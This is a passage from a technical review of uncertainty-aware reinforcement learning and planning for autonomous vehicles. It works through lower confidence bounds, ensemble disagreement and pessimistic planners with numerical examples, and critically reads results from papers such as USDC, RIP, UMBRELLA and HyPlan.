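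*Monte Carlo dropout*, which Marvi and colleagues used on neighbouring cars, runs one trained network several times with different parts switched off at random. It takes less computation than an ensemble, but the spread of the outputs depends on how much of the network the designer chooses to switch off, however much data there is.

To capture randomness in the traffic itself, which none of these spreads is meant to measure, a *distributional* network learns the whole distribution of possible returns, usually as a list of quantiles. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalises an estimate that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where 10% of returns fall below it. In the earlier merge, where the return is 10 with probability 0.98 and −100 otherwise, the standard deviation of the return is 15.4. If five networks all predicted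 exactly that distribution, their disagreement would be zero, but 2% of merges would still end in a collision.

### Five networks at the slip road

With $\mu(s,a)$ for the mean of the networks' Q-values and $\sigma(s,a)$ for their standard deviation, the LCB rule chooses

$$a_{\text{LCB}} = \arg\max_a \left[\mu(s,a) - k\,\sigma(s,a)\right].$$

The designer sets $k$, and $k = 0$ selects the action with the highest mean value. Suppose five networks estimate the value of merging as 9, 8, 9, 2 and 7, and the value of waiting as 6, 6, 5, 6 and 5. Merging has a mean of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 2.61, while waiting has a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49.

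| Rule | Merging | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 | 5.6 | Merge |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 4.39 | 5.11 | Wait |
| Lowest estimate | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| Average of the lowest two | 4.5 | 5 | Wait |
| Average of the lowest three | 5.67 | 5.33 | Merge |

The choice flips where the penalty cancels merging's lead in the mean, at $k = 1.4/(2.61 - 0.49) \approx 0.66$.

Nearly all of merging's penalty comes from the fourth network. Without it, merging would have a mean of 8.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83, and the vehicle would merge at $k = 1$ by a wide margin. The fourth network's training data may have included a driver who did not yield, or the network may simply fit its data badly, but the rule applies the same penalty in either case.

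The bound also penalises disagreement that comes from an unusually high estimate. If the five estimates for merging were 7, 7, 7, 7 and 17, the mean would be 9 and the standard deviation 4. The bound at $k = 1$ would be 5.0, slightly below the 5.11 for waiting, so the vehicle would wait even though every network's estimate is higher for merging than for waiting.

### The lowest estimate and the k-of-N rule

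Taking the lowest estimate in the ensemble avoids that problem, and He and colleagues did this with two value networks during training. But the lowest estimate tends to fall as the ensemble grows. For normally distributed estimates, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of fifty is 2.25 below. The ensemble's size therefore sets the degree of caution, even if the designer didn't intend it.

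*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill et al., 2021) uses a rule that falls between taking the lowest estimate and taking the mean. Its *k-of-N* method draws $N$ networks, finds the $k$ under which the current policy does worst, improves the policy under those, and repeats. Here $k$ is the number of networks, not the multiplier in the LCB. With $k = 1$ and a large $N$, the rule approaches the worst case, and with $k = N$ it uses the plain average. For large $N$, it approximates the CVaR over the networks. In the example, 2-of-5 favours waiting over merging, and 3-of-5 favours merging.

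Because k-of-N evaluates the whole policy, it can also hedge by mixing actions. Always waiting has a worst-case value of 5. A policy that merges one time in six and otherwise waits has a worst-case value of 5.33, because the network with the lowest value for merging has a high value for waiting. An LCB is computed separately for each action, so it doesn't account for this benefit of mixing.

### A worst case over networks

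An LCB is itself a kind of worst case. Let an adversary replace the equal weights $1/N$ in the ensemble's mean with other weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and limit the change with the chi-squared distance from the robust MDP. Then

$$\mu - k\sigma = \min_{w} \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^N w_i Q_i \,:\, \sum_{i=1}^N w_i = 1,\ \ N\sum_{i=1}^N \left(w_i - \tfrac1N\right)^2 \le k^2 \right\}.$$

The adversary does the most harm by taking weight from each network in proportion to how far its estimate lies above the mean. For merging at $k = 1$, the fourth network's weight rises from 20% to 58%, while the weights of the two networks with estimates of 9 drop to about 5% each. The weighted average is then 4.39.

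The formula gives a true worst case only while every weight stays positive. For merging, this holds up to a $k$ of about 1.3. At $k = 2$, the bound is 1.78, which is lower than any of the five estimates.

More importantly, the set contains only mixtures of networks the designer has already trained. If all five were trained in IDM traffic, reweighting them can't produce a driver who never brakes. The interval planner of Leurent and colleagues, by contrast, allowed for every driver within a stated range of parameters.

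### Why exploration adds what caution subtracts

A program that can still experiment adds the uncertainty to the mean instead of subtracting it, which gives an *upper confidence bound*. In the example with $k = 1$, merging then scores 9.61 and waiting 6.09. If the estimate for merging is too high, trying it produces data that lower the estimate, and in a simulator a failed merge does no damage. A program that learns from a fixed record cannot try the merge, and on a public road trying it may cause a crash.

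*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what goes wrong without the penalty. Two actions have true average rewards of 1 and 0, and each observation adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The record contains many trials of the better action but only one of the worse. Choosing the action with the higher observed average picks the worse one about 16% of the time, even with many more trials of the better action, because the worse action's single observation can be high by chance.

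For an action tried $n_a$ times, among $A$ actions and with an accepted error rate of $\delta$, their penalty is

$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4A/\delta)}{n_a}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 trials of the better action, the penalty is 0.10 for the better action and 3.19 for the worse one. The worse action is now chosen only if its one observation exceeds about 4.1, which happens in about 2 of every 100,000 records.

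The loss from this caution has a limit. With high probability, every true reward $r(a)$ lies within $b_a$ of the observed average $\bar r(a)$. If $a^\star$ is the best action and $\hat a$ the one with the highest lower bound, then

$$r(a^\star) \le \bar r(a^\star) - b_{a^\star} + 2b_{a^\star} \le \bar r(\hat a) - b_{\hat a} + 2b_{a^\star} \le r(\hat a) + 2b_{a^\star}.$$

The first and last steps use the confidence interval, and the middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lower confidence bound. The program therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, so it needs plenty of data only about that action.

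This result has a drawback for driving, because the penalty favours the actions most common in the recorded data. If the recorded drivers nearly always merged and rarely waited, waiting gets the larger penalty, and the program may merge under the LCB rule. The penalty steers the program away from actions with little data, which are often but not always the dangerous ones.

### What the theorem for LCB-Q covers

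*LCB-Q* extends the idea to sequences of decisions. It goes through a fixed dataset of transitions $(s, a, s')$ and, on meeting a pair $(s,a)$ for the $n$-th time, updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta_n)\,Q(s,a) + \eta_n\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - b_n\right].$$

The step size $\eta_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows, the penalty $b_n$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and $V(s)$ is the highest value that any action in $s$ has reached so far. Without $b_n$, this is ordinary Q-learning.

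The theorem that Chen and colleagues present says that, with high probability, the resulting policy's expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, once the number of samples exceeds a constant and a logarithmic factor times

$$\frac{S\,C^\star}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, and $C^\star$ measures how well the data cover the optimal policy. It is the largest ratio between how often that policy visits a pair $(s,a)$ and how often the pair appears in the data. If the optimal policy visits a pair that the data can't contain, $C^\star$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

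The theorem also assumes a finite table of states and actions, known rewards, and independent samples from the real system. It does not cover neural networks, and its proof uses a different penalty from the standard deviation of an ensemble. That penalty, $b_n$, is very large. With 100 states, five actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a million samples, $b_n$ exceeds the highest possible return of 10 until a state-action pair has appeared about 21,000 times, even with its constant set to 1, but the average pair would appear only 2,000 times. A version that first estimates the transition model needs fewer samples, with $(1-\gamma)^3$ in place of $(1-\gamma)^5$, but traffic has far too many states for either. The theorem supports subtracting uncertainty in principle but does not give a value for $k$.

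### Subtracting when learning or only when acting

LCB-Q puts the penalty into the training target, so uncertainty about a later state lowers the value of every action that leads there. These penalties accumulate over time, as pessimism does with rectangular sets, so a penalty of 0.5 at every step lowers a value by 5 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The method of Yu, Bai and colleagues also trains on lower bounds. It uses a small ensemble whose last layers are random, and a term that pushes the predictions apart on unfamiliar actions. They show that its penalty matches a theoretically justified one, but only where values are linear in known features.

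The alternative is to train the networks normally and subtract the penalty only when choosing an action. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the rule $\mu - k\sigma$, plus a bonus for actions that resemble the recorded ones. It needs protection from overestimates because it samples 1,024 candidate actions at each step, and the highest of about a thousand normally distributed errors averages 3.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 for the highest of five. Removing the LCB could lower scores and move the chosen actions further from typical recorded ones. The tests used simulated walking robots and mazes, with no traffic.

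Subtracting only at the end lets an engineer change $k$ without retraining, but it may leave out uncertainty about what happens later. Suppose signalling now always leads, one second later, to the merge that the five networks value between 2 and 9. If each network learns from its own estimate of the later state, discounted by 0.9, the disagreement carries back, and the estimates for signalling have a standard deviation of 2.35. If all five learn from the average, they have the same target, 6.3, and the disagreement disappears. The intersection method of Yu, Li and colleagues uses the average as its target, so the networks' disagreement mostly reflects uncertainty about the present step.

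### An intersection without traffic lights

USDC, a framework from Yu, Li and colleagues at Tongji University, combines an ensemble with a safety filter but does not choose actions by an LCB. Each network in the ensemble learns a distribution of returns, and the policy learns to maximise the CVaR of that distribution, averaged over the networks. This penalises bad outcomes within each network's distribution but not disagreement between networks. If the five numbers for merging and waiting were CVaRs, the policy would merge, because the average is 7.0 for merging and 5.6 for waiting.

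The next stage uses this disagreement. A control barrier function, the same kind of filter as the safety shield of Smith and colleagues, corrects the policy's acceleration and steering. It becomes stricter as uncertainty rises, where uncertainty combines the spread between networks with the spread of returns within each network. The networks then vote between the original action and the filtered one. The original is used if the share of networks that rate it at least as high as the filtered one exceeds the percentile of the current uncertainty among recent values. In the example, four of the five networks rate merging above waiting, so merging would be used if the uncertainty were below its 80th percentile. At the 10th percentile, one network's vote would be enough, even if the other four rated the filtered action higher.

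Yu, Li and colleagues tested USDC in highway-env on left turns, right turns and driving straight across, with ten other cars that follow an improved IDM and yield according to priority. Their main baseline was DSAC, a version of SAC that learns a distribution of returns. They trained every method three times and tested it on 200 episodes per task. An episode counts as frozen if it takes more than 20 seconds. A frozen car may still arrive or crash later, so the rows can add up to more than 100%.

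| Method | Success | Frozen | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAC with a plain network | 69.2% | 1.5% | 30.2% |
| DSAC | 84.5% | 3.0% | 14.7% |
| USDC without the filter | 89.5% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| USDC | 93.2% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Filter applied to every action | 73.3% | 27.8% | 2.8% |

The risk-averse ensemble on its own made the smallest difference, reducing collisions from 88 to 63 in 600 episodes. Chance variation in the test episodes is unlikely to explain this drop, but chance variation across the three training runs could. Replacing the plain network with one designed to relate the vehicles to one another had apparently already halved collisions before the ensemble was added. Adding the filter and the vote to the ensemble reduced collisions from 63 to 22.

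The best evidence for using uncertainty is the comparison with a filter that acts all the time. Collisions were about equally rare, 22 against 17, but the car that always followed the filter froze in more than a quarter of its runs, and in 48% of those where it went straight across. The vote therefore saved a lot of time with few or no extra collisions. Yu, Li and colleagues did not test a vote with a fixed threshold, so it isn't clear how much of this gain came from the uncertainty estimate and how much from having the networks compare the two actions at all. They also acknowledge that the filter looks only one step ahead and doesn't account for how the other cars' states will change.

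### A roundabout and a weighted training loss

*An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty only during training. A *decision transformer* predicts the next action from recent states and actions and the return still to be earned, much as a language model predicts the next word. Zhang and colleagues trained one such network, the teacher, on 5,400 roundabout drives produced by Monte Carlo tree search. They then trained a second network, the student, on the same drives, giving more weight to moments when the teacher's predictions were uncertain.

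The measure of unsureness is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities for the five actions,

$$H = -\sum_{a} p(a)\ln p(a),$$

which is 0 if one action has all the probability and 1.61 if all five are equally likely. The student simply takes its most probable action. This is not an LCB, and nothing in the procedure makes the student more careful when it is unsure, although the paper's conclusion describes it that way. Entropy also isn't purely epistemic. If the expert drives show two equally good ways to enter the roundabout, the teacher ought to split its probability between them, and more data won't change that.

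On the roundabout in highway-env, the student collided in 1.25% of episodes and an unweighted decision transformer in 6.00%. The student reached its exit in 98.75% of episodes, compared with 94% for the unweighted transformer, and its average speed was slightly higher. The reported standard deviations are consistent with 400 episodes per method, which would mean 5 collisions for the student and 24 for the transformer. That is a clear difference between these two networks, but the comparison appears to use only one trained network of each kind.

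The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. Zhang and colleagues set the largest weight to 1.3 times the smallest. In test drives, the unweighted network's entropy averaged 1.15 with a standard deviation of 0.02. An entropy of 1.15 corresponds, for example, to a 64% probability for one action and 9% for each of the others. If the entropy varied as little on the training drives, most weights differed by about 2%. Such a small change seems unlikely to prevent four out of five collisions. Training several students with equal weights would show how much the collision rate varies by chance.

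SAC's reported collision rate is 1.50%, but its standard deviation of 7.06 matches a rate of 0.5%, or 2 collisions in 400. If the standard deviation is right, SAC crashed less often than the weighted transformer. However, it also drove far more cautiously, reaching its exit in 60% of episodes and standing almost still for six seconds on average.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) is the baseline closest to an LCB, because during training it lowers the values of actions missing from the data. It crashed in 49% of episodes, which poor tuning may partly explain. But the data contained only expert drives by the tree search, with few examples of what follows a bad decision, and staying close to the recorded actions did not keep the car from crashing.

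### When the networks agree and are wrong

An LCB protects only against errors on which the networks differ. Suppose all five were trained in IDM traffic, where cutting in looks safe. They might estimate the value of merging at 8.9, 9.0, 9.1, 9.0 and 9.0, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the driver behind is looking at a phone, the true value of merging may be −1. No positive $k$ makes the vehicle wait, because waiting has the larger standard deviation and raising $k$ widens the gap in favour of merging.

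Mohammedalamen and colleagues measured how often an ensemble is wrongly confident about unfamiliar inputs. They trained 2,000 networks to predict rewards for labelling handwritten digits. A correct label earned 1, a wrong label earned 0, and an eleventh action, asking for help, always earned 0.25. They then tested the ensemble on pictures of clothing and letters, which were not in its training data. Asking for help was the sensible response to most of these pictures.

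| How the program chose | Help requested, clothing | Help requested, letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-20, policy judged over all pictures together | 29% | 6% |
| 1-of-20, policy judged on one picture at a time | 89% | 68% |

A single network, treated as correct, chose the option of asking for help on about 2% of the clothing and 1% of the letters. The ensemble did much better, but even its most cautious setting, applied to one picture at a time, still labeled 11% of the clothing as digits. Mislabeling some letters is excusable because an O looks like a zero, but a shoe doesn't look like any digit. The ensemble was much less cautious when the program used the network that was worst over all the pictures together, because that network could still be confident about many individual pictures. Driving is closer to the single-picture case, since a car decides about the situation in front of it.

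A given $k$ does not correspond to a fixed probability that the true value lies above the bound $\mu - k\sigma$. For $k = 1$, that probability would be 84% if the mean were unbiased and $\sigma$ were the true standard deviation of a normal error. But an ensemble's $\sigma$ measures how far the networks differ from one another, and they may share an error of any size. Five networks are also too few to estimate the spread well. If their estimates are normally distributed, the spread across many more such networks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the one calculated from five. In practice, designers tune $k$ for performance. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that $k = 1$ worked best on the walking robots and $k = 3.5$ on one group of mazes.

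A designer could calibrate $k$ by collecting, say, 500 traffic states not used in training and simulating each one 200 times with the action that the LCB rule selects. Averaging the returns for each state removes most of the randomness of the traffic and gives an estimate of the action's true value. The designer would then raise $k$, repeating the simulations whenever the selected action changes, until the bound lies below that estimate in 95% of the states. The simulations should use the selected actions because the rule tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. The 95% would hold on average for states like those 500, in that simulator. If the simulated drivers follow IDM, the calibrated $k$ still gives no protection against a driver who doesn't brake.

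## How do planners use learned predictions they do not fully trust?

A lower confidence bound scores one action at a time by its estimated value. A planner can also learn to predict the traffic, use its predictions to test whole sequences of actions, and penalise those with uncertain outcomes. The interval planners did this using a formula for each driver, with bounds on its parameters. The planners described here learn from data and have no such formula to bound, so they estimate their prediction errors from how much several networks disagree.

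Most of them use some version of *model predictive control*, a loop with four steps:

1. Propose a set of action sequences, each a few seconds long.
2. Predict the outcome of every sequence with each of several learned models.
3. Score each sequence by its average predicted cost plus a multiple of the models' disagreement.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, observe the result, and start again.

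Step 3 is the LCB rule with the sign reversed, because a high cost is bad. Step 4 limits the effect of poor long-range predictions, because the planner replaces most of them before the car reaches the point they describe.

### A robot that learns from slow collisions

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues applied this loop to a small quadrotor and a radio-controlled car in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017). A robot has to collide with things to learn what causes collisions, and they wanted those collisions to happen at low speed.

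Their networks predict only whether a collision will happen. Each one takes a camera image and a planned sequence of controls and puts out a number $f$, which the logistic function $L(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$ turns into a probability. Bootstrapping and dropout provide the spread of $f$, and the planner uses the cautious estimate

$$\tilde P = L\left(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[f]}\right).$$

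The penalty goes inside the logistic function because networks whose raw outputs differ widely can still all give probabilities near zero. Suppose two networks output −12 and −6. Both give a collision probability below 0.3%, and adding two standard deviations to the average probability gives only 0.4%. The formula with $\lambda = 2$ instead adds two standard deviations to the average raw output before applying the logistic function, which gives 4.7%.

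The cost of a collision grows with the square of the speed $v$, so the planner can reduce it by slowing down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target speed is 1.2 m/s and the total cost is $(1.2 - v) + 5\tilde P v^2$. The average $f$ is −4 in both a familiar and an unfamiliar place, which corresponds to a collision probability of 1.8%. In the familiar place the standard deviation is 0.5, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate $\tilde P$ is 2.9% and the best speed is the full 1.2 m/s. In the unfamiliar place the standard deviation is 3, so $\tilde P$ is 27% and the best speed is 0.37 m/s. Driving slowly there produces data, including some gentle collisions. As the networks learn from these data, their predictions converge and the robot speeds up.

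In simulation, the penalty made collisions during training happen at lower speeds, but too large a penalty also slowed learning. To test whether the uncertainty estimates were responsible, Kahn and colleagues replaced the disagreement with a constant. Constants of up to 10 made training no safer, while a constant of 100 made it much safer but kept the quadrotor far below its target speed. This suggests that the planner has to be cautious in the right places, though they tested no constants between 10 and 100.

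The real quadrotor learned to fly around a single obstacle. With the penalty, it had far fewer collisions, especially at high speed, but its final performance was worse. The car made 200 runs of up to five seconds in each experiment. With the penalty, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s, but this evidence is weak because there were only two experiments per setting. After training, the car avoided a collision in almost 70% of runs with or without the penalty.

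The penalty therefore made training gentler but did not make the car safer after training. The obstacles were also stationary, so slowing down was always a safe response to uncertainty. On a motorway, a car that brakes because its networks' predictions differ may be hit from behind.

### Plans that no model finds implausible

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, use disagreement to choose a path in an unfamiliar place. Their method, *robust imitative planning* (RIP), is imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, because it learns from expert drives and has no reward. Each network $q_k(y \mid x)$ estimates how likely an expert in scene $x$ would be to drive along path $y$. The planner chooses

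$$y^\star = \arg\max_y \left[\min_k \log q_k(y \mid x) + \log p(\mathcal{G} \mid y)\right],$$

where the last term favours paths that end near the goal $\mathcal{G}$. Two variants replace the minimum with the average or the maximum over the networks.

Suppose a car that has seen only ordinary junctions reaches a roundabout, and three networks give three paths these log-likelihoods:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Worst | Average | Best |
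|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −8 | −6 | −8 | −5.0 | −1 |
| Round it the wrong way | −9 | −1.5 | −7 | −9 | −5.8 | −1.5 |
| Along the curve | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 | −3.3 | −3 |

The worst-case and averaged versions follow the curve, but the best-case version drives over the island because one network assigns that path too high a likelihood. The averaged version is also fairly cautious because it averages the natural logarithms of the likelihoods. If one of three networks assigns a path a likelihood a million times lower than the others do, the average falls by 4.6.

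A low score means that an expert would be unlikely to drive that way, but the maneuver may still be safe. If no expert in the training data made an emergency stop, all the networks may give one a low score.

Filos and colleagues built a benchmark, CARNOVEL, in the CARLA simulator. The networks learned from the simulator's autopilot in one town, then drove through hills, roundabouts and other scenes that were not in the training data. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation. Each entry below gives the success rate, then infractions per kilometre.

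| Version | Unusual turns (70 runs) | Busy town (110 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74%, 5.6 | 47%, 8.5 | 70%, 6.9 | 20%, 6.2 |
| Best case | 69%, 7.9 | 51%, 3.7 | 75%, 5.5 | 6%, 6.8 |
| Average | 84%, 7.9 | 65%, 5.9 | 98%, 0.3 | 38%, 5.5 |
| Worst case | 87%, 4.9 | 63%, 3.2 | 88%, 1.8 | 42%, 4.3 |

The paper's tables label infractions in thousandths per kilometre, but its text reports them per kilometre, which is the only plausible unit for drives of a few hundred metres.

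Over all 270 runs, the averaged version succeeded 188 times, the worst-case version 186, the single network 142, and the best-case version 137. Using several networks clearly helped, except when the planner relied on the most optimistic prediction. Taking the minimum instead of the average made almost no difference to success. The worst-case version had fewer infractions in three of the four settings, but these figures vary too much between runs to show a reliable difference.

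Even the worst-case version of RIP failed in 58% of roundabout runs. Better perception would probably not have been enough, because a rival method that used the true traffic state from the simulator never completed a roundabout. Disagreement among the networks was a useful warning of a crash four seconds ahead, and a variant of RIP requests help from an expert driver when disagreement is high.

The choice of candidate paths also matters. Searching a fixed list of 64 typical paths was 20 times faster than adjusting a path step by step. It worked as well in familiar scenes but noticeably worse in new ones, presumably because a list drawn from one town has few paths that fit a roundabout. *Mimir* (2025) raises another practical objection to ensemble planners for driving, which is the resources needed to train and deploy several models.

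### Separating uncertain drivers from uncertain networks

RIP's networks predict what an expert would do in the ego vehicle's place. They do not predict how other drivers would respond to a particular plan. Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues (2021), in *UMBRELLA*, learn such a model from recorded driving, some of it poor, together with rewards. Each network in their ensemble predicts the next state as

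$$s_{t+1} = f_k(s_t, a_t, z),$$

where $z$ is a set of random numbers that stands for what the other drivers decide. Different values of $z$ in the same network give different possible futures, which represent aleatoric uncertainty. Different networks with the same $z$ show how much the prediction depends on training, which is epistemic uncertainty.

Without $z$, a network trained to minimise squared error predicts an average of the possible futures. If another car will either pull 10 metres ahead or drop 10 metres back, the average puts it alongside, where it will not be in either case.

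UMBRELLA keeps $z$ fixed throughout each simulated future, because people rarely change their driving style within a few seconds. A policy that imitates the recorded drivers proposes the actions, with some noise added, and a value network estimates the return beyond the planning horizon. The planner then combines the $N$ simulated futures, giving more weight to actions from those with a high return $R_n$:

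$$a_t^\star = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^N e^{\kappa R_n} a_t^n}{\sum_{n=1}^N e^{\kappa R_n}}.$$

This formula accounts for randomness but can favor risky actions. Suppose the other driver yields in half of the futures. Merging returns 10 if the driver yields and 0 otherwise, and waiting always returns 6. Waiting has the higher average, but with $\kappa = 1$ and equally many samples of each action, merging gets 96% of the weight. Almost all of that weight comes from the futures where the driver yields, so merging's failures in the others hardly count. A smaller $\kappa$ weakens this effect.

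A pessimistic variant, UMBRELLA-P, uses only the futures from the network with the lowest total return. The pessimism applies only to the choice of network, because the planner still favours whichever of that network's futures happen to turn out well.

Diehl and colleagues tested both on recorded traffic from an American motorway and on an unprotected left turn in CARLA with six other cars. The main baseline, MBOP, plans the same way but without $z$. In CARLA, success also required finishing within a time limit.

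| Method | Motorway | Left turn, familiar starts | Left turn, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELLA | 60% | 63% | 43% |
| UMBRELLA-P | 53% | 50% | 53% |
| MBOP | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| Imitation policy alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each left-turn figure comes from 30 scenarios. Across both sets, UMBRELLA succeeded in 32 of 60 scenarios and MBOP in 14, so predicting several futures clearly helped. The evidence that pessimism helps is much weaker. From new starting positions, UMBRELLA-P succeeded in 16 of 30 scenarios and UMBRELLA in 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

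On the motorway, the other cars replayed their recorded paths and could not react. Diehl and colleagues noticed that UMBRELLA-P tended to stay in its lane and get hit from behind, a collision that a real driver behind it might have avoided. The reward was also a poor guide to safety, a problem that better predictions alone would not fix. MBOP and both versions of UMBRELLA earned a higher average reward than the recorded human drivers, who never crashed.

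### How prediction errors grow

Small errors in a prediction can become large ones within a few seconds. Suppose a network underestimates the deceleration of the car ahead by 0.2 m/s². The car's predicted position is wrong by 0.1 metres after one second, 2.5 metres after five and 10 metres after ten.

That calculation assumes a constant error in acceleration. In a learned model, the error can grow because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how this can make a model fail over long horizons even when each step is accurate. If the network puts the ego vehicle two metres too far forward, it may predict that the driver behind will yield when that driver will actually speed up, and its later predictions will build on that mistake. The predicted states may also stop resembling the training data, which makes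 the network less accurate.

Wu, Huang and Lv (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, had to decide how long a prediction to trust. They train a steering policy partly on imagined drives, which start from a real state and continue for $k$ steps inside a learned model. They use a bound on how far the policy's real return can fall below its return in the model, which simplifies to

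$$2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_M}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\varepsilon_M$ is the model's error in one step, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has changed since it collected the real data. Longer imagined drives show the consequences of the current policy, which shrinks the left-hand term, but they add model error to the right-hand one. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the bound only while $\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_M$. With $\gamma = 0.97$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best length is 23 steps if $\varepsilon_M$ is 0.05, 4 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more. The bound is useful only for comparing lengths, because at 23 steps it allows a loss more than five times the highest possible return.

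Since the model's error varies from one situation to another, Wu and colleagues shorten the imagined drive where their five networks disagree:

$$k^\star = k_{\text{base}} - \omega\,\sigma^2(s).$$

In CARLA, Wu and colleagues' method learned 42.8% more efficiently than SAC, which uses no imagined drives. A baseline whose imagined drives always lasted five steps ended slightly below SAC, and with ten-step drives it did not improve at all. In tests after training, Wu and colleagues' policy and SAC's performed about equally well, so shortening the drives saved training time but did not improve the final driving. The policy controlled only the ego vehicle's steering, and the training scene had only three stationary cars and two pedestrians.

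Later work applies the same idea more widely. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) looks further ahead where its ensemble is confident. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026) trains cooperating vehicles and uses disagreement to restrict the traffic its world model generates.

More accurate long predictions do not always lead to better decisions. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, for a legged robot, a model trained on variable-length predictions stayed coherent for 160 steps, while one trained on eight-step predictions broke down. Policies trained in the two models showed no clear difference. A larger penalty for uncertainty did narrow the gap between imagined and simulated performance, and it also lowered the imagined reward.

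Planning only a short way ahead also has a drawback. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that decisions still depend on what happens beyond the reliable prediction horizon. Suppose the ego vehicle is overtaking a lorry and would meet an oncoming car in eight seconds. A planner that looks four seconds ahead finds no conflict when the vehicle pulls out. By the time the planner detects the oncoming car, the ego vehicle may be alongside the lorry.

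### Searching less where values are reliable

A planner can use a learned value estimate to account for the distant future, as UMBRELLA does, but it then needs a way to determine when to trust that estimate. *HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) addresses this problem for a car that meets pedestrians whose destinations it cannot observe. The planner keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden parts of the state, and searches a tree of possible actions and observations. The search only decides whether to accelerate, slow down or keep the current speed, while a separate path planner handles the steering.

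HyPlan estimates the value of each belief with a network that has learned from the planner's own decisions. It runs the network ten times with dropout to get a mean and a variance. It then corrects both numbers based on how large the network's errors were, relative to its predicted standard deviations, on separate calibration scenes. If errors are typically three times as large as predicted, for example, the correction widens the spread accordingly.

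The search uses the corrected mean $\tilde\mu$ as an upper bound on the value of belief $b$. Its lower bound is

$$L(b) = (1-\varphi)\,L_0(b) + \varphi\,\tilde\mu,$$

where $L_0$ is a simple pessimistic estimate based on a possible collision and $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, is higher when the corrected variance is lower. The search stops extending a branch when the two bounds are close. If $\tilde\mu$ is 8 and $L_0$ is −40, the gap is 4.8 at $\varphi = 0.9$ and 38.4 at $\varphi = 0.2$. Unlike the penalty of Kahn and colleagues, uncertainty here does not count against an action. It makes the planner examine the action's consequences in more detail.

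Pfaffmann and colleagues used a CARLA benchmark of about 23,000 scenes, half of them for testing. The scenes feature crossing pedestrians and are modelled on the most critical situations in a German accident study.

| Method | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief planner without learning | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
| Learned policy alone | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
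| LEADER, a planner with learned attention | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 s | 267 ms |
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |

HyPlan had a third fewer crashes than the belief planner without learning and took about a third less computing time. It examined about 16 beliefs per decision, compared with 543, and spent most of its planning time running the network. It also had fewer crashes than LEADER, but the difference is small enough to be chance, even with some 11,500 test scenes. The reduction in near misses is more convincing, but HyPlan also took the longest of all the methods to reach its goal, so slower driving may explain part of the reduction.

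In ablation tests of HyPlan, the version without calibration was the fastest and the least safe, because its search relied on optimistic values and stopped too early. The safest version kept the calibration and never used the network's output to cut the search short, but it was also the slowest. The planner's model also assumes that pedestrians walk straight to their destinations and that sensors are free of noise, and calibrating the values does not remove errors in these assumptions.

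### Faster search and older problems

Faster computation would reduce the need to cut the search short. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rearranges a belief planner so that an ordinary processor can simulate many futures in parallel. The rearranged planner builds search trees 227 to 1,073 times faster than a leading serial planner, and in one example considered more than 10,000 futures within 14 milliseconds. Jin and colleagues also report better driving on nuPlan than leading learned planners.

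The speed depends on a strong assumption. The planner draws futures from a learned traffic predictor, then assumes that after its first action, which lasts two seconds, it will know which future it is in. It can therefore pick the best follow-up separately for each future:

$$Q(b,a) \approx \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K \left[R(s,a) + \gamma V_k(s'_k)\right].$$

This is the careless calculation from the earlier roundabout example, except that it takes an average instead of a minimum. It therefore overestimates the value of entering if the other car's route is still unclear after two seconds. It also gives no value to edging forward for a better view, because it assumes that all the uncertainty will be resolved anyway. A later stage tests the path chosen for each future against other futures, which should catch some of these mistakes.

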